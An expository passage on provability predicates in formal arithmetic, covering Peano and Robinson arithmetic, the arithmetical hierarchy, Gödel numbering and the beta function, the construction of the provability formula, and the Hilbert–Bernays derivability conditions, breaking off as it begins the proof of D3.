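# Provability predicates and reflection principles in arithmetic

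## Background on formal arithmetic, proof and truth

A provability predicate is a formula of arithmetic that is true of a number exactly when that number encodes a sentence with a proof from some fixed set of axioms. A reflection principle states, also in the language of arithmetic, that sentences with such proofs are true. Both grew out of work around 1930 by Kurt Gödel, who found that a theory about whole numbers can also serve as a theory about its own proofs. Logicians have since used them to compare the strength of theories. Philosophers use them to ask what else a person is committed to by accepting a set of axioms, and some researchers on artificial agents have used them to model a program that acts only on what it can prove.

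The subject needs little formal machinery, but that machinery must be exact because it is easy to confuse provability with truth.

### The language and the axioms

The language of arithmetic has few symbols: 0, the letter S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the usual logical signs (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is"). The variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number 3 has no symbol of its own and is written SSS0. In general, the numeral of n is the string with n copies of S in front of 0. The difference between a number and its numeral matters because proofs contain only symbols, and because some structures that satisfy the axioms contain objects that no numeral names.

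A formula such as ∃y (y + y = x) expresses that x is even. It is neither true nor false until x has a value. A sentence is a formula with no such free variable, so it is either true or false of the natural numbers.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of these numbers, "first-order" meaning that its variables range over numbers and never over sets of numbers. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel’s incompleteness theorems*, gives it six basic axioms, which hold for all x and y:

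- Sx ≠ 0
- if Sx = Sy, then x = y
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

To these PA adds induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language, the following is an axiom:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

By the induction axioms of PA, if 0 has a property expressed by a formula, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still tell from the shape of a sentence whether it is one of them.

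Proving a general statement about numbers usually requires induction. For example, the third axiom says that x + 0 = x, but the basic axioms without induction do not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. With induction the proof takes two steps. The third axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx by the fourth. Robinson arithmetic (Q) drops induction and adds only the axiom that every number except 0 comes directly after some number. Q proves 0 + SS0 = SS0, and the same for every other numeral, but it does not prove the general statement. It also cannot prove that addition is associative, as Cheng notes. The gap between proving every instance and proving the generalisation recurs in the study of reflection.

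### What counts as a proof

A formal proof in a theory T is a finite list of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. The last formula on the list is the theorem. Here is a proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)), an axiom
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from line 1 with S0 for x and 0 for y
3. ∀x (x + 0 = x), an axiom
4. S0 + 0 = S0, from line 3
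5. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 2 and 4, putting equals for equals

Someone who doesn't know what a number is could check a formal proof, because checking only requires comparing each line with the axioms and the rules. Raatikainen's encyclopedia entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* makes this part of the definition of a formal system by requiring that an algorithm can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. Modern proof checkers apply the same idea to richer logics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code for the checker Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Lean community certified it the next day, well before people could understand it.

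A machine that can check proofs in T can also list the theorems of T. It runs through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and prints the last line of each string that is a proof. Every theorem eventually appears. A sentence that has not appeared after a billion steps may still be a theorem, since its proof may be longer than any string checked so far. For any consistent theory that contains Q, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem.

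### Sentences that a search can settle

Logicians classify sentences by how much searching it would take to settle them. The classification starts with bounded formulas, in which every quantifier is bounded, meaning it has the form "for every x up to t" or "there is an x up to t". For example, "x is prime" can be written as a bounded formula because any factors of x are no larger than x. Once the free variables of a bounded formula have values, a finite calculation decides whether it is true.

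A Σ1 sentence consists of one or more existential quantifiers ("there is") followed by a bounded formula. For example, the sentence stating that x² = 61y² + 1 has a whole-number solution with y greater than 0 is Σ1. A search through y = 1, 2, 3 and so on first finds a solution at y = 226,153,980, and checking it takes only arithmetic. If there were no solution, the search would go on forever, and no stage of it would show that none exists. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed, in work that Matiyasevich completed in 1970, that every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to one stating that some polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

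A Π1 sentence consists of "for every" followed by a bounded formula. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Each even number can be tested in finitely many steps, because the primes must be smaller than the number. Such testing could refute the conjecture by finding a counterexample, but could never prove it. The conjecture was still open in December 2026, when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used it as a test case for machine-checked proof. The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1, and vice versa.

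Every true Σ1 sentence has a proof even in Q. The lecture notes *Robinson's Arithmetic* explain that Q can prove or refute every bounded sentence by calculation, so a true Σ1 sentence can be proved by supplying a number that makes it true. True Π1 sentences are not guaranteed to have proofs. If PA neither proves nor refutes Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true, since PA would refute it if there were a counterexample.

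The two most important sentences in this subject are at this level. "This sentence has a proof in T" is Σ1 because it asserts that a search through proofs succeeds, and "T is consistent" is Π1 because it asserts that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 never succeeds.

The classification continues by alternating quantifiers. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y …" and a Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where the remaining formula contains only bounded quantifiers. For example, the statement that an equation has only finitely many solutions is Σ2, because it means that there is a number beyond which nothing is a solution, and its negation, that the equation has infinitely many solutions, is Π2. In general, Σn and Πn sentences have n alternating blocks of quantifiers, with Σn sentences beginning with "there is" and Πn sentences with "for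 every". Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one in this hierarchy.

The same sorting of formulas yields theories weaker than PA. The theory IΣn allows induction only for Σn formulas. These theories grow strictly stronger as n increases, and their union is PA. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, every theorem of PA is provable in some IΣn.

Elementary arithmetic (EA) is weaker still. Cheng defines it as Q with induction for bounded formulas only, plus the axiom that exponentiation always has a value. A bounded formula can express "z is x to the power y", and bounded induction proves that it obeys the usual rules, but the extra axiom is needed to prove that such a z always exists. The numbers that encode proofs grow quickly when one joins proofs together or substitutes into them, and the axiom guarantees that large enough numbers exist to encode the results. EA is therefore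 strong enough to reason about formulas and proofs. It is also weak enough to serve as a neutral base, because if adding a statement of trust to EA gives a stronger theory, little of that strength can have come from EA.

### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

A correct proof shows that its last line follows from the axioms. Whether the last line is true depends on the axioms, and one might require any of several grades of reliability from them.

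The least demanding condition is consistency, meaning that the theory proves no contradiction. Schwarz's textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* states this in several ways: the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation, it does not prove a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, or there is at least one sentence it does not prove. These are equivalent in classical logic because everything follows from a contradiction. Consistency is a fact about strings of symbols, and one can define it without mentioning what the strings mean.

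A theory of arithmetic is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so soundness depends on what the sentences mean. (Logicians also use "sound" in a different sense, for a system of logical rules that proves only valid sentences.) A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. This condition is weaker than soundness but stronger than consistency. If a Σ1-sound theory proves that an equation has a solution, the equation has one.

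Every sound theory is Σ1-sound, and every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Neither converse holds. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound, an example Schwarz sets as an exercise. The new theory is consistent because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency. It is not Σ1-sound because the added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, asserting the existence of a proof that does not exist. A theory can also be Σ1-sound, so that every equation it proves solvable has a solution, and still prove a false Σ2 sentence.

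A consistent theory that contains Q never proves a false Π1 sentence. If the sentence were false, it would have a counterexample, which the theory could verify by calculation, and the theory would then contradict itself. So a consistent theory containing Q may be wrong when it proves that a search succeeds, but not when it proves that a search fails.

### Numbers beyond the numbers

We can see how the theory "PA together with 'PA is inconsistent'" can be consistent by looking at its models. A model of a theory of arithmetic is a structure (a collection of objects with operations such as addition and multiplication) in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. A nonstandard model also satisfies the axioms but contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

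The easiest nonstandard models to picture are models of Q. One consists of the natural numbers and two further objects, a and b, each of which is its own successor. For every x in the model, x + a = b and x + b = a, and for every natural number n, a + n = a and b + n = b. With a suitable multiplication, all the axioms of Q hold in this model. But 0 + a = b, so the sentence "0 + x = x for every x" is false in it, and Q therefore cannot prove that sentence.

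PA excludes this oddity because induction proves that no number is its own successor, but it cannot exclude all such oddities. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 shows that every consistent theory has a model, so if PA is consistent, PA plus the sentence "PA is inconsistent" has one. In that model, some element satisfies the formula "y encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Since PA is assumed consistent, no ordinary number encodes such a proof, and PA proves this separately for each numeral 0, S0, SS0 and so on. The element therefore has no numeral and is one of the extra elements. Although it satisfies the formula for being a proof, no finite list of formulas corresponds to it. There is also no smallest extra element, because the predecessor of an extra element is itself extra. Raatikainen uses the same reasoning to show that any theory of this kind has nonstandard models because it is incomplete.

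### Hilbert's aim and Gödel's results

The German mathematician David Hilbert put the consistency of arithmetic on his list of open problems in 1900, and in the 1920s he made consistency proofs the centre of a research programme. By then mathematicians were reasoning freely about infinite sets, and contradictions had turned up in early set theory. Hilbert proposed to set the infinite objects aside and study the proofs, which are finite strings. If elementary "finitary" reasoning about strings could show that no proof ends in 0 = 1, then even someone who distrusted infinite sets would have grounds to accept the theory's Π1 theorems, for the reason given above.

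In 1930, as Raatikainen recounts, Gödel tried to prove the consistency of analysis by means of arithmetic and found that he needed a notion of truth. Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can define provability, so the two must differ. If everything provable is true, it follows that some truths have no proof. Because truth was a suspect notion in Vienna at the time, Gödel reworked the argument to avoid it. He told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about the result on 26 August 1930 and announced it in a discussion at Königsberg on 7 September. An abstract that October added the unprovability of consistency. John von Neumann, who had been in the Königsberg audience, worked out this second result independently and sent it to Gödel in November. The full paper appeared in 1931.

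The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form and with an improvement J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, states that any consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is not enough, and it has a complete set of axioms. The second theorem states that such a theory, if it includes slightly more arithmetic, does not prove its own consistency.

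Schwarz points out that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not have been reassuring, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. But if a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove the strong theory consistent either. This is what damaged Hilbert's programme, because finitary reasoning was supposed to be such a weaker part.

Mathematicians continued to trust PA, and most of them believe that its theorems are true, which is more than believing that it is consistent. That trust goes beyond the axioms, although much of it concerns only numbers and finite strings, as the axioms do. How much can a theory express about the reliability of its own proofs, and how much of that can it prove?

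## Writing "this sentence has a proof" as an arithmetical formula

The variables of PA range over numbers, so a formula of PA can be about proofs only if numbers represent them. In his 1931 paper, Gödel assigned a number to every symbol, every string of symbols and every list of strings, and he replaced notions such as "formula" and "proof" with arithmetical conditions on those numbers. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Arithmetization of Syntax* traces the idea of numbering expressions back to Leibniz. Each step of Gödel's construction is elementary, but there are many steps, and some of the details affect what a theory can prove.

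### Numbering symbols, strings and proofs

The choice of numbers for the symbols is arbitrary. This one will do:

| Symbol | 0 | S | = | + | × | ( | ) | ¬ | → | ∀ | x₀, x₁, x₂, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11, 12, 13, … |

The remaining logical signs are abbreviations. For example, ∃x φ is short for ¬∀x ¬φ.

A string of symbols now corresponds to a list of numbers, and prime factorisation lets us code the list as a single number. The code of the list n₀, n₁, n₂, … is 2^n₀ · 3^n₁ · 5^n₂ · …. The string "0=0" corresponds to the list 1, 3, 1, so its Gödel number is 2^1 · 3^3 · 5^1 = 270.

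Decoding works because a number has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 12 is 2^2 · 3^1, which codes the string "S0", and 18 is 2^1 · 3^2, which codes "0S", though "0S" is not a term of the language. The number 10 is 2 · 5, which codes no string because it skips the prime 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* uses the same method but assigns the equals sign the number 5, so "0=0" has the Gödel number 2430. The textbook chapter's symbol numbers leave room for infinitely many function and relation symbols, and its Gödel number for "v₀ = 0" has more than 450,000 digits. Nobody has to write such numbers out, because the method only requires a mechanical procedure for converting each expression to its number and back.

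A proof is a finite list of formulas, so we can code it by applying the same method to the Gödel numbers of its lines. If every equation of the form t = t is an axiom of the logic, then "0=0" is a one-line proof. Its only line has Gödel number 270, so the code of the proof is 2^270, a number with 82 digits. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) instead has the axiom ∀x (x = x), so the proof takes three lines: that axiom, the logical axiom ∀x (x = x) → 0 = 0, and the conclusion.

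The number 2^270 also codes the string consisting only of the variable x₂₅₉, whose symbol number is 270. This causes no ambiguity in the construction, because each formula treats its number in only one way, either as a string of symbols or as a list of strings.

### Coding lists with addition and multiplication

The language of arithmetic has signs for addition and multiplication but none for powers, so it cannot yet express the coding just described. The obvious definition of powers would be circular here, because it uses lists, and the code for lists uses powers. Under that definition, z = x^y if some list starts with 1, each later entry is x times the one before, and the entry at position y (counting from 0) is z. For 2^3 = 8, the list is 1, 2, 4, 8.

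Gödel escaped the circle with a second way of coding lists, which uses remainders. His β function takes three numbers:

β(c, d, i) = the remainder of c on division by 1 + (i + 1)d

A pair of numbers c and d codes a list, and β extracts the entry at position i. For example, if c = 666 and d = 6, the divisors for positions 0, 1 and 2 are 7, 13 and 19. Since 666 = 95 · 7 + 1 = 51 · 13 + 3 = 35 · 19 + 1, the remainders form the list 1, 3, 1, which again represents "0=0".

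Remainders need only addition and multiplication. The statement β(c, d, i) = z amounts to

z ≤ (i + 1) × d ∧ ∃q ≤ c (c = q × (1 + (i + 1) × d) + z)

and this is a bounded formula.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees such a pair for every list, provided that no two divisors share a factor greater than 1 and each divisor is larger than the corresponding entry. In the example, there are 7 · 13 · 19 = 1729 possible combinations of remainders, and the numbers from 0 to 1728 produce each of them once. We can find the right number by listing those that leave remainder 1 on division by both 7 and 19, which are 1, 134, 267, 400, 533, 666 and so on, in steps of 133. The first of these to leave remainder 3 on division by 13 is 666.

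Taking a factorial always gives a suitable d. Notes from the University of Birmingham use w!, where w is at least as large as the length of the list and every entry in it. Here the length is 3 and the largest entry is 3, so d = 3! = 6. To see that no two divisors share a prime factor, suppose a prime p divides both 1 + (i + 1)d and 1 + (j + 1)d, with i smaller than j. Then p divides their difference, (j − i)d. It cannot divide d, or it would also divide 1, so it must divide j − i. But j − i is smaller than the length of the list, and d is a multiple of every such number, so p divides d after all, a contradiction. PlanetMath's *Gödel's beta function* adds that if d is at least as large as every entry, each entry is smaller than its divisor and can therefore occur as a remainder.

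With β, the definition of z = x^y no longer depends on powers:

∃c ∃d (β(c, d, 0) = 1 ∧ ∀i < y (β(c, d, i + 1) = β(c, d, i) × x) ∧ β(c, d, y) = z)

In a blog tutorial, Dimen (2025) instead requires that *every* list that starts with 1 and multiplies by x at each step have z at position y. Any two such lists agree up to position y, so the two definitions hold of the same numbers. The version with "there is" is Σ1 and the version with "every" is Π1. A relation with both kinds of definition is decidable, because one can search for a witness that it holds and for a counterexample at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed. A formula is Δ1 if PA proves it equivalent both to a Σ1 formula and to a Π1 formula.

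The Open Logic Project points out that the β lemma gives no method for joining two lists or adding an entry to one. But once powers are definable, lists can also be coded with prime powers, which makes joining them easy. The β lemma is now part of Mathlib, the standard library of the proof checker Lean. According to Mathlib's *Gödel's Beta Function Lemma*, the library keeps this coding separate from its general-purpose coding of lists because β is easier to prove arithmetically definable.

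The same method works for any computation. A computation is a list of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, so "the program outputs m on input n" can be written as "there is a list of states that starts with n, obeys the rule and ends with m". Church states that every decidable relation on numbers has a formula that *represents* it in Q. This means that when the relation holds of some numbers, Q proves the formula for their numerals, and when it fails, Q proves the negation. Church calls the proof "very technical but conceptually easy".

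A program can check proofs, so some formula represents proof checking in Q, meaning that Q proves the correct answer in each individual case. Later arguments also need a theory to prove general facts about its proofs, for instance that joining two proofs gives a proof. Whether the theory can prove these facts depends on how the formula expresses the checking, so logicians build the formula to follow the ordinary definition of a proof step by step.

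### Recognising formulas and axioms

The basic operation on codes is joining strings. The string "0=" has the code 2^1 · 3^3 = 54, and "0" has the code 2. Joining them moves the exponent of the second code to the next free prime, which gives 54 · 5 = 270. We can use this operation to define others that build larger formulas. The function impl, for example, takes the codes of φ and ψ to the code of (φ → ψ) by joining a left bracket, φ, an arrow, ψ and a right bracket.

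Terms are usually defined inductively: 0 and the variables are terms, and if s and t are terms, then so are Ss, (s + t) and (s × t). To turn this into a condition on one number, the textbook chapter uses a *formation sequence*, a list that shows how to build the term step by step. For SS0 the list is 0, S0, SS0. A number x codes a term if some list ends with the expression coded by x and every entry is 0, a variable, or the result of applying S, + or × to earlier entries.

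The search for such a list is bounded. A term with k symbols needs at most k entries in its formation sequence, and none of them has a code larger than x, so it is enough to check lists up to a size computable from x. Formulas work the same way, but are built from equations using ¬, → and ∀. The resulting condition is Form(x), "x codes a formula".

Next come the axioms. The six basic axioms of PA are particular sentences with particular Gödel numbers a₁, …, a₆, so the condition for being one of them is simply x = a₁ ∨ … ∨ x = a₆. Induction is harder because it supplies infinitely many axioms and a formula can mention only finitely many numbers. However, every induction axiom comes from a formula φ by the same recipe. If ind is the function that takes the code of φ to the code of the induction axiom for φ, then x codes an induction axiom when

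∃b < x (Form(b) ∧ x = ind(b))

The search can stop at x because φ is part of its own induction axiom and therefore has a smaller code. The logical axioms also need a bounded search. The Open Logic Project's *Axiomatic Derivations* shows that one can test whether a number n codes an instance of ψ → (χ → ψ) by looking for codes b and c smaller than n that yield n when put in the places of ψ and χ.

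Let Ax_T(x) be the formula that picks out the non-logical axioms of a theory T. For PA it combines the two conditions above.

The construction also works for theories whose axioms a machine can list but cannot reliably distinguish from other sentences, as notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The usual reason is a trick that William Craig published in 1953, which replaces each axiom Aₙ in the list A₀, A₁, A₂, … with the conjunction of n + 1 copies of itself. The theorems stay the same, and a machine can now recognise the axioms because the number of copies shows how far to run the listing.

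### Checking a proof and searching for one

Church's system has two rules for deriving a line from earlier ones. Modus ponens leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and generalisation leads from φ to ∀x φ. Write (y)ᵢ for the entry at position i in the list that y codes, and all(v, b) for the code of the formula that puts "for every v" in front of the formula coded by b. Then Prf_T(y, x) is the formula stating that y codes a list of formulas that ends with x and that for every position i in the list at least one of these holds:

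- (y)ᵢ is a logical axiom
- Ax_T((y)ᵢ)
- ∃j < i ∃k < i ((y)ₖ = impl((y)ⱼ, (y)ᵢ))
- (y)ᵢ = all(v, (y)ⱼ) for some j < i and some variable v with a code below (y)ᵢ

For example, the pair y = 2^270 and x = 270 passes. The list coded by y has one entry, 270, which is also the last. It codes "0=0", which is a logical axiom because it is an equation with the same term on both sides. The number y = 2^10500, however, does not code a proof. Its only entry is 10500 = 2^2 · 3^1 · 5^3 · 7^1, which codes "S0=0". This is not an axiom, and there are no earlier lines for it to follow from.

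The test is mechanical because y contains all the information required, and each search inside Prf_T has a limit computable from y. Therefore, if T contains Q, it proves Prf_T(p, a) when p is the numeral of a proof and a is the numeral of the sentence proved, and it refutes Prf_T(p, a) for every other pair of numerals.

The provability predicate puts one quantifier in front:

Prov_T(x) := ∃y Prf_T(y, x)

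This quantifier is unbounded. The code of a proof is always larger than the code of its last line, as 2^270 is larger than 270, so a proof limits how large its theorem can be. But no algorithm can compute, from the code of a theorem, an upper bound on its smallest proof code. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem by checking every number up to the bound, which is impossible for a consistent theory containing Q. So Prov_T is Σ1 and has no equivalent bounded formula. Provability is the only undecidable notion among the syntactic notions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines in this way.

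Suppose a sentence φ is not a theorem of T, and write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of its Gödel number. Then T can refute Prf_T(p, ⌜φ⌝) for each numeral p, but T does not necessarily prove ¬Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

Consistency takes one more step. In the official notation 0 = 1 is "0=S0", with Gödel number 2^1 · 3^3 · 5^2 · 7^1 = 9450. So Con(T) is the sentence

¬∃y Prf_T(y, ⌜0=S0⌝)

where the quoted part abbreviates a numeral with 9450 copies of S.

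*A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2019) compares this sentence with two other ways to express consistency. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used the statement that no formula is provable together with its negation, and Gödel used the statement that some formula is not provable. PA proves all three equivalent for the predicate constructed here, but Kurahashi shows that PA does not prove them equivalent for some other formulas that are true of the same theorems.

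Textbooks usually leave much of this construction to the reader, and carrying it out in full took a long time. Natarajan Shankar began checking the incompleteness theorems by computer in 1986. According to Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), one later version of the second theorem assumed several of the necessary facts as axioms, and another replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets. Their own version, in Lean 4, is to their knowledge the first complete one entirely within arithmetic. The main difficulty was reasoning about a formal system inside another, which was itself inside Lean. To avoid writing out formal proofs at the inner levels, they showed that the required statements hold in every model of the theory, then used the completeness theorem to conclude that proofs exist. They still had to write down Con(T) explicitly,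 because the theorem is about that particular sentence.

### Putting a number into a quoted formula

So far the quoted formula has been fixed, but many statements about provability concern a family of sentences, such as "for every x, the sentence stating that x equals itself has a proof". The formula ∀x Prov_T(⌜x = x⌝) does not express this, because ⌜x = x⌝ is the numeral for one particular number, the code of the formula x = x. If x is the variable x₀, that number is 2^11 · 3^3 · 5^11, or 2,700,000,000,000. The numeral contains no variable for the quantifier to bind.

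The statement requires a function that takes a number n, forms its numeral, substitutes that numeral for x, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. The textbook chapter defines this function in two parts.

1. The function num takes n to the code of its numeral. The code of "0" is 2, and each further step puts another S in front, so num(0) = 2, num(1) = 12, num(2) = 180 and num(3) = 6300.
2. The substitution function goes through the formula symbol by symbol. It copies each symbol, except that wherever the variable occurs free it inserts the numeral.

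Logicians mark the combined operation with a dot over the variable. The expression ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝ stands for the Gödel number of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral of x into φ, so its value depends on x. For the formula x = x, ⌜ẋ = ẋ⌝ is 270 when x is 0, 808,500 when x is 1 (the sentence is "S0=S0"), and 21,462,861,420 when x is 2. The language has no symbol for this function, so Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) is short for the formula expressing that there are numbers w and z such that w codes the numeral of x, z codes the result of substituting that numeral into φ, and Prov_T(z).

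The dots separate two claims that are easy to run together:

- ∀x Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝): each instance of φ has a proof, and different instances may have quite different proofs.
- Prov_T(⌜∀x φ(x)⌝): a single proof covers all the instances.

For example, when T is Q and φ(x) is 0 + x = x, the sentence with the dot is true and the other is false.

The dots also allow the same variable to occur inside and outside the quotation, as in ∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)). Here the value of x determines which sentence is said to be provable, while the φ(x) outside the quotation is about x itself.

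In a nonstandard model of PA, x also ranges over nonstandard elements. PA proves that num(x) exists for every x, so these elements have numerals in the model too. For ∀x Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) to hold there, Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) must therefore hold for the nonstandard elements as well as for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Which choices are harmless

This construction requires choosing a numbering, a proof system, and a formula that picks out the axioms. Grabmayr (2020), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with Regard to Numberings*, takes this three-way division of the choices from Albert Visser and asks whether the unprovability of consistency depends on the numbering.

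Whether T proves Con(T) can depend on the numbering, if any assignment of different numbers to different strings counts as one. Grabmayr gives the theorems of T the even numbers and all other strings the odd numbers. "x has a proof in T" then becomes "x is even", and Con(T) becomes the statement that a certain odd number is not even, which T proves easily. But no program could compute this numbering, because it would have to determine whether any given string is a theorem of T.

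In one of Grabmayr's less obvious examples, a program can calculate the code of a compound expression from the codes of its parts for S, +, ×, =, ∧ and ∀, but not for ¬, and consistency is still provable. Grabmayr's condition is that a program can tell which numbers are codes and can calculate the code of two joined strings from their separate codes. The second incompleteness theorem holds for every numbering that meets this condition. Coding by prime powers meets it, and so does storing the string as a text file and reading the file as one long binary number.

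The choice of notation for formulas makes no difference either, within similar limits. The sentence "every number has a successor" is ∀v∃v′ = Svv′ in Polish notation, which needs no brackets, and other systems replace strings with tree diagrams. Frank Ramsey suggested negating a formula by writing it upside down, so that negating it twice would restore the original. *A Step Towards Absolute Versions of Metamathematical Results* (Grabmayr 2023) extends the earlier result to all notations that meet a computability requirement of this sort.

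Some textbooks define proofs as lists of formulas and others as trees, whose codes contain the codes of their subtrees. Standard systems prove the same theorems, and PA can verify that a proof in one converts into a proof in another, but a weaker theory may not be able to. Removing every use of a lemma can make a proof so much longer that EA cannot prove that a system that forbids lemmas is equivalent to the usual one. Anyone working over EA therefore has to state which kind of proof Prf_T refers to.

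The formula Ax_T needs the most care. Visser writes it as a subscript on the provability sign, which shows that Prov depends on a formula and not just on a set of axioms. Kurahashi requires that PA prove the formula for the numeral of n exactly when n codes an axiom, and notes that a Σ1 formula meeting this condition yields a Σ1 provability predicate. Many formulas meet the condition for the same theory, and some yield consistency sentences that are not equivalent. Cheng notes an example devised by Solomon Feferman.

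If a theory has finitely many axioms, the obvious formula for defining them is the one that lists their codes. Visser (2008), in *Can we make the second incompleteness theorem coordinate free?*, showed that if a finitely axiomatised theory can code lists of its own objects, its consistency statement can be characterised uniquely, up to equivalence provable in EA. PA has infinitely many axioms, and no finite set of sentences can replace them, so its axiom formula has to describe them by their form.

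## Checking the formula against the derivability conditions

The formula Prov_T is true of exactly the numbers that code theorems of T. This alone does not tell us what T can prove about it, since a theory may settle every single case of a question and still not prove the general statement. Most uses of a provability predicate rely on three further properties, the derivability conditions. For all sentences φ and ψ:

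- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).
- D2: T proves Prov_T(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜ψ⌝)).
- D3: T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

D2 expresses within T that modus ponens applied to theorems yields a theorem. D3 expresses within T that if φ has a proof, then the sentence "φ has a proof" also has one. Many authors, including Norrish (2025) in *Computability and Incompleteness*, write □φ for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), so D3 becomes □φ → □□φ. The first incompleteness theorem needs only D1, as *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out, while the second also needs D2 and D3.

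### D1: running the proof checker inside the theory

Suppose T proves φ, and let p be the numeral for the code of a proof of φ in T. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T contains Q, so T proves Prf_T(p, ⌜φ⌝). T therefore proves ∃y Prf_T(y, ⌜φ⌝), which is Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

For example, the sentence "0=0" has number 270, and its one-line proof has code 2^270. T therefore proves that 2^270 codes a proof of the sentence with number 270, and so that the sentence has a proof. This second proof is too long to write out, because the numeral for 2^270 contains 2^270 copies of S, but D1 requires only that it exist.

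The converse of D1 holds if T is Σ1-sound. Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is a Σ1 sentence, so if such a T proves it, the sentence is true, which means that T proves φ. If PA is consistent, the converse fails for the theory "PA together with 'PA is inconsistent'", which proves that 0 = 1 has a proof but does not prove 0 = 1.

D1 is easy to confuse with the claim that T proves the sentence

φ → Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)

If T is sound, the implication "if φ is true, then φ has a proof in T" is false for some φ, because the first incompleteness theorem supplies a true sentence with no proof in T. T therefore cannot prove the implication for that φ. The rule of generalisation similarly lets us pass from a theorem φ(x) to ∀x φ(x), but the corresponding implication can be false. For example, "if x = 0, then every x is 0" is false when x is 0.

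The mistake often comes from applying D1 under an assumption. To prove an implication, one usually assumes the first part and derives the second. Assuming φ gives a one-line proof of φ, but that proof uses φ as an extra axiom, so it is a proof in T + φ, not in T, and D1 does not give Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). The online post *Löb's Lemma* warns against this step for PA, because under an assumption X the box still refers to proofs in PA, not in PA + X.

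### D2: joining two proofs

Suppose y codes a proof of φ → ψ and z codes a proof of φ. Write out the first proof, then the second, then the line ψ. The result is a proof of ψ, for these reasons:

1. The lines of the first proof have the same lines before them as they did originally, so they are still justified.
2. The lines of the second proof have moved down by the length of the first. If one of them followed from lines j and k, it now follows from the same two lines in their new positions.
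3. The last line, ψ, follows by modus ponens from the last lines of the two original proofs.

For example, "(0=0→(0=0→0=0))" is an instance of the logical axiom ψ → (χ → ψ). If its Gödel number is a, then 2^a codes a one-line proof of it. If b is the Gödel number of "(0=0→0=0)", then joining this proof to the one-line proof of "0=0" and adding "(0=0→0=0)" as the last line gives a proof with code 2^a · 3^270 · 5^b.

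For D2, T has to prove that, for every proof y of φ → ψ and every proof z of φ, joining y and z and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ. T can verify this for any particular pair of proofs by calculation, but in a nonstandard model y and z may also be nonstandard elements that satisfy Prf_T, with a nonstandard number of lines. T therefore needs a general argument, using induction, that the joined list exists and satisfies every clause of Prf_T. Because Prf_T follows the ordinary definition of a proof step by step, the ordinary argument can be carried out in T. Some other formulas are true of the same pairs of numbers, but the provability predicates defined from them do not satisfy D2.

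### D3: proving true Σ1 sentences, from outside and from inside

D3 states D1 inside T, but the proof of D1 does not establish it. That proof started from an actual proof of φ and used its numeral. D3 assumes only that some y satisfies Prf_T(y, ⌜φ⌝), and this y may have no numeral. Proving D3 therefore requires formalising, as a theorem of T, the fact that T proves every true Σ1 sentence.

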